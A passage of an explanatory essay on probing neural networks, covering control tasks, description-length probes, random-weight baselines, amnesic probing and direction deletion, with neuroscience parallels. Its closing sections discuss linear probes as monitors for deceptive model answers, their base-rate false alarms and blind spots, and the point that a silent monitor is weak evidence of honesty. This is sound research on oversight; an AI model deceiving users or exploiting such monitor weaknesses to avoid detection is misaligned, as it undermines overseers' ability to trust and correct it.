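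A linear decoder can also pick up features that no neuron could. One of the broader biases that may explain the stripes experiment follows the map of the visual field in V1. Voxels tend to respond slightly more to stripes that point towards the centre of gaze, so a voxel covering the area directly above the centre responds more to vertical stripes, and one covering the area beside it responds more to horizontal stripes. A weighted sum over all of V1 can turn this coarse pattern into an estimate of tilt. For Ivanova and colleagues, a linear decoder can therefore be both too strict and too permissive.

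They suggest letting the decoder use only a few neurons, which would be closer to real readout. This won't work with fMRI, where one voxel mixes the signals of thousands of neurons. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because a researcher can record every unit and look up exactly how the next layer combines them. The 2021 paper recommends only that researchers studying usability give precise reasons for the limits they choose.

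### Measuring the complexity of a mapping

Another option is to let the probe be fairly expressive and measure how much it had to learn. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as sending a message. Alice has the activations and the correct tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a good probe, the message is short, because a tag to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A tag with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a nearly certain tag takes almost none. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message has to cover that as well, and the minimum description length is the total number of bits for the tags and the probe.

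Voita and Titov calculate it in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly, and a weight costs less if its exact value doesn't matter. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the tags for the first 0.1% of the data without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on those. They use it to encode the next 0.1%, retrain on everything sent so far, and carry on with larger and larger blocks. For K possible tags and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the length is

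L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(tags from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ examples and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. A probe that learns quickly makes the message short.

They tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's task, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, the MLP got 96.3% of the random tags right and 93.7% of the real ones, so its selectivity was negative. The variational code was still shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267 for the random ones. On the first recurrent layer, the figures were 85 and 470. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On that recurrent layer, it kept 55 units in the probe's first hidden layer and 35 in its second for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random ones.

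Description length was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of MLP size and depth. On the fixed word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random task than for the real one, or failed to separate them properly, in eight of the ten. Description length separated them correctly in all ten. But every probe was an MLP with one or two hidden layers, so these results are little evidence of how the measure would behave with a very different kind of probe.

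Description length agrees with accuracy on the ranking of ELMo's layers. Real tags took 85 kilobits to encode from the first layer and 103 from the second. But random tags also took fewer kilobits from the first layer, 470 against 612. If we subtract the real code length from the control code length, as selectivity does with accuracies, the second layer leads by 509 to 385. So part of speech and word identity are both easier to extract from the first layer, and we can't tell from the code lengths whether one explains the other.

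Ivanova and colleagues recommend description length as one of three measures of complexity that could replace the division into linear and nonlinear decoders. The simplest of the three is the number of parameters, which standard statistical criteria already penalise. Hewitt and Liang's decoders show that parameter count can be a very poor measure of complexity. ELMo produces 1,024 activations per word, so a linear decoder for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP with 10 hidden units has under 11,000. Yet the MLP learned 80.6% of the random tags, compared with 71.2% for the linear decoder.

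Description length can account for such differences, and it favors probes that use only a few of their inputs, but a researcher has to fix a class of models and decide in advance which of them count as simple. Sample complexity, the number of training examples a probe needs to reach a given accuracy, avoids that choice and can be used to compare very different probes, though it doesn't necessarily capture the range of mappings they could learn. It overlaps with the online code, which is closely related to the area under a probe's learning curve. To assess how usable a feature is, Ivanova and colleagues would try a range of mappings. They would treat a simpler mapping as a sign that later areas are more likely to use the feature.

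### Control tasks in 2026

Control tasks are still in regular use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy and takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the feature. That inference is too strong, because Hewitt and Liang's linear decoder had a selectivity of 20.6 even when ELMo's recurrent layers were untrained.

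The original control task also suits some features poorly. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative throughout training for two syntactic features, the length of a word's link to its parent and the word's depth in the tree. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, so random tags attached to words were easier to decode than the real values. For features of short word sequences, selectivity was instead higher than the real score, because none of the test sequences had occurred in training and the control probe did worse than predicting the average. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, uses no control task for a similar reason. Its test words never appear in the training set, so memorising words would not help the probe.

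Other researchers have designed controls for the shortcuts their own probes might take. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, looks for signs that a network saw a benchmark's questions during training by testing whether a probe can tell them from unseen questions. Random labels aren't a sufficient control for this, because the two sets of questions may differ in style or topic. Braun therefore adds, as a further control, the best classifier one can build from those surface differences.

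Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had to account for position in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a study of two language models that write out their reasoning, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 sets of questions. They copied the activations from one point in the written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer at once. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise. They then trained a linear decoder to predict the label from the activations alone, and scored it by how often it ranked a random recovering example above a random failed one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the decoder averaged 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

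Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a decoder could do well from the model's position in the reasoning alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test this. One gives every example at a given position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang gave every "watch" the same random tag. A decoder can solve this task only by using position, and the control decoders averaged 0.62 for LLaMA and 0.60 for Qwen.

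The other control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among examples at the same position. This preserves each position's true success rate but breaks the link between each example and its label. Control decoders scored only 0.55 and 0.53, so position alone explains very little of the original result. This control is more useful than random labels because it measures how much the shortcut helps on the real task, rather than how well a decoder can exploit a shortcut in principle. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 decoders, though it was just 0.04 for Qwen on questions about cause and effect, where the decoder itself scored only 0.52.

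## Testing whether the network learned the feature and uses it

Even after a researcher has ruled out memorisation and other shortcuts, a good probe score doesn't show that the network learned the feature or uses it. For example, a probe may be able to read part of speech from a network that never learned it, because the words alone nearly determine their parts of speech. Or the network may have learned part of speech but not use it to produce its output. Researchers test the first possibility by running the same probe on networks with random weights, and the second by removing the feature from the network and measuring the effect on its behaviour.

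### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, which tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, found some that appeared to respond to the emotional content. If a researcher tests 10,000 irrelevant voxels at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

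*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar false discoveries in artificial networks. Correcting for the number of tests removes the easy cases, but some probes do far better than chance on a network that has never been trained. The paper's remedy is to compare a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher makes, say, 100 copies of the network with random weights, trains the same probe on each, and counts the copies that score at least as well as the trained network. If that number is n, then

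p = (1 + n) / (1 + 100).

If training made no difference, the trained network would be one of 101 equivalent networks and would have a 1 in 101 chance of scoring highest. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.01. Twenty untrained copies are enough to get a p-value below 0.05.

The researchers first used linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews based on BERT's activations, averaged over the words of each review. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 random copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

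A random network can do this well because it still gives each word its own starting vector, and random layers preserve much of that information. A probe can then learn from its own training examples that "wonderful" usually means a good review. Averaging over the words probably helped the random copies further, since it discards most of what a trained network might add by using word order.

A network can fail this test even when its activations carry the information. BERT's activations clearly carry information about sentiment, since the probes did better than guessing. The test found no evidence that training had made sentiment easier to read than it already was from the words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about the layers that failed on part of speech.

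The result also depends on which weights are random. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning that the predictions accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. The random copies hardly differed from one another, so even a modest gain amounts to many standard deviations. This comparison excludes geography already present in the word vectors, although the model learned those in training too.

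A control task randomises the labels, while a random-network baseline randomises the network instead. A probe can pass one check and fail the other. For instance, Hewitt and Liang's linear decoder was selective even when ELMo's recurrent layers were untrained, so training those layers can't explain its selectivity.

### Features that a network doesn't need

Even if a probe finds a feature more accurately in a trained network than in a random one, that doesn't show that the trained network needs the feature. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a feature was useless, then probed for that feature.

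The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. From 392,702 training pairs, the researchers kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs couldn't use tense to choose an answer, because tense never varied. For comparison, they trained the same network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences. The verbs in the probe's test set didn't occur in its training set, so memorising words wouldn't help.

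With one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training; guessing would give 50%. Across four types of network, the difference was at most two percentage points. Probes for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object gave similar results.

Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same recurrent network from random word vectors and trained it on all the pairs, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A researcher who says that a network "learned" tense should therefore specify the stage of training in which this happened.

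The separation by tense was imperfect because the automatic labels agreed with an established set only about 89% of the time. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial data. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the task was to determine whether both strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe detected whether a string contained one with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks did the main task equally well but kept less information about the c, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may retain information it doesn't need.

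Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, make a similar argument about neuroscience. The "decoder's dictum" is their name for the assumption that successful decoding is strong evidence of what neural activity represents. They reject it because a decoder can succeed with information that the brain doesn't use. On their definition, a representation must carry information, and its role in the system must depend on that information.

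Their examples come from brain areas that neuroscientists already understand well. Decoders read the direction of motion more reliably from V1 than from MT+, even though most neurons in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion. A directional bias in V1's responses, absent from MT+, appears to explain the difference. A researcher who knew only the decoding scores would have wrongly concluded that V1 is the area specialized for motion, and someone probing a new artificial network usually has little other evidence.

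### Removing the feature

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly. They removed a feature from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Their method starts with a linear decoder, whose weights define directions in the space of activations. If w is one such direction, scaled to length 1, and h is a word's activations, then

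h′ = h − (h · w)w

removes whatever h contains along w. The decoder can no longer read anything from that direction, but a new decoder may find the same feature elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained another decoder, removed its directions, and repeated this until a new one did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. For part of speech with 12 tags, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 directions in BERT's last layer.

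Removing that many directions could harm BERT's predictions whatever those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted correctly about 94% of the time before any directions were removed.

| Feature | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) | Word accuracy, feature removed (%) |
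|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to parent | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Part of speech and phrase boundaries showed the clearest contrast. A probe could read both, but BERT's performance fell by 32 points when the 12 part-of-speech tags were removed and didn't fall when phrase boundaries were. Across the six features, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with how much the feature mattered. Six features are too few to estimate a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a readable feature needn't matter to the output at that layer. The result for grammatical relations is not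 very informative, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves almost nothing of the activations.

The removed directions may also have carried other information that correlates with the feature. To check, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the final word-prediction step. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, about the same as when they added the labels and retrained without removing anything. With grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had also removed information that the labels couldn't replace.

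The kinds of mistakes BERT made are further evidence that it uses part of speech. In another version of the test, the researchers hid the word, so BERT had to infer it from the context. Removing the 12 tags lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. After the removal, BERT predicted nouns or verbs for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before. For example, it replaced "and" with "rotate".

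A result at one layer may not hold at another. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers did reduce its accuracy. BERT may use that information in those layers but no longer depend on it by the last layer.

If removing a feature from a layer impairs the network, that also doesn't show that the layer processes the feature. *Probing artificial neural networks* warns that removing part of speech from an early layer will impair the network even if the processing happens several layers later, because the later layers will lack the information they need. However, when Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words visible, probes on the layers above recovered most of their usual accuracy. Their method removes only what a linear decoder can read, so later layers may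 have rebuilt the feature from what remained.

### Why deleting one direction isn't enough

A common shortcut is to delete only the single direction that a probe has found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the feature is usually still there afterward, so researchers can't conclude that the network needed the feature if performance drops, or that it didn't use the feature if performance doesn't drop.

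Suppose a network stores a value y twice, so that its activations are (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the first copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. Performance collapses if the rest of the network relies on the first copy and stays the same if it relies on the second. Either result shows which copy the network uses, but not whether it could perform the task without y.

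Jiang tested this on small networks of five types trained to track a property of a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity) or how deeply its brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the same layer. In one network that tracked brackets, the probes were 100% accurate both before and after the deletion. In another that tracked parity, accuracy was 98.7% before and 98.8% after.

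Jiang then removed directions one after another, as Elazar and colleagues had, and found that the networks had needed the information all along. On parity and a second task, which involved combining permutations, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single direction was deleted. When up to 100 of the 128 directions in a layer were removed, they lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. They lost at most 4% when equally many random directions were removed.

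Even this test can fail to remove all of the feature. In many of the networks, a new probe could still read some of it after 100 removals. In one run on parity, a new probe did no better than chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task. The information had presumably survived in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The layer where a feature is easiest to read also differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. Jiang further trained two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on brackets. Probes did best at the last layer of both models, but deletion did the most damage at the eighth of 12 layers in Pythia and the twentieth of 24 in Mamba. Neither method locates the computation that tracks brackets.

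Even completely removing a component may not reveal its effect if another component carries the same signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the signal, so removing one unit at a time would suggest that neither matters. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, so the researcher needs to try both interventions to see whether A has any effect.

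### Deception probes

AI safety researchers want to detect deception from a model's activations, since a deceptive answer may look just like an honest one. They could train a linear probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers and use it as a monitor. The evidence they need depends on whether they want to catch deception or describe how the model represents it.

A deception monitor only has to work, like a decoder that turns brain activity into images. It can use any signal that correlates with deception, as long as the correlation holds on new topics, for new kinds of lies and after the model is trained further.

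That standard is still hard to meet. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive answers but also 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven would be correct. If the probe's false-alarm rate doubled on unfamiliar topics, only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

The probe should also beat a classifier that sees only the text, or there is little reason to look at the activations. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) compared the two on a different problem, predicting facts about the path a language model did not choose in an artificial environment. The probe was right in 2.0% of paired cases, while a baseline given the text and the model's choice was right in 19.5%. Sion adds that failing to detect something shows only that a particular instrument did not find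 it. By the same reasoning, a monitor that raises no alarm is weak evidence that a model is honest.

To claim that a model represents its own intention to deceive, a researcher would need to rule out other things the probe might have detected. For instance, if every deceptive example came from a prompt that told the model to lie, the probe could be detecting the instruction. The researcher would have to test the probe on lies told without such instructions, compare the model with random networks, and change the activations to see whether the model becomes more or less deceptive without losing its knowledge of the facts.

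Neuroscientists face the equivalent question about people. In their 2024 paper on multilevel interpretability, He and colleagues note that parts of the prefrontal cortex are active during deception, but that researchers still debate whether those areas cause it. In one experiment, magnetically stimulating the brain influenced how often people chose to deceive, a kind of evidence decoding can't provide.

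### Combining methods

He et al., with Ivanova as a senior author, argue that no single method can explain a behaviour such as deception. They organise the methods by the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For a cash register, the computational level is that it adds numbers, the algorithmic level is that it adds decimal digits and carries, and the implementation level is the gears or silicon that do this. Probes belong to the algorithmic level because they test what information a system holds and in what form. Removing or replacing parts of a network belongs to the implementation level.

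To study deception, they would first define which behaviour counts as deceptive and measure it while varying the prompts and the model's training. The definition also matters for probes, because a probe trained on badly defined labels will learn the wrong distinction. Next, they would look for layers whose activations consistently separate deceptive from honest answers, and check whether different kinds of deception come from one algorithm or several. Finally, they would locate the parts of the network that track the facts, the model's intention and the user's beliefs, and intervene on them. Findings at one level would narrow the possibilities at the others. He and his colleagues think that interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level.

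Researchers also need to combine interventions, because copying activations from one input into the processing of another can show that they are sufficient to change the output, but not that they are necessary. In the pretrained Mamba model, for example, Jiang found that copying the activations at one late layer restored 97.5% of the difference between the correct and corrupted outputs on parity, but deleting any single direction at that layer did not hurt performance.

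He and colleagues recommend looking for evidence that two functions are separate with a double dissociation, a test from the study of brain damage. Damage to one part should impair the first function but not the second, and damage to another part should do the reverse. A researcher might look for one set of activations whose removal stops a model from deceiving but leaves its factual knowledge intact, and another whose removal impairs its factual knowledge but not its ability to deceive. Even a clear result might not apply to other models, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Networks can also compensate for damage, so an intervention that identifies a cause of deception may still fail to stop the deception.
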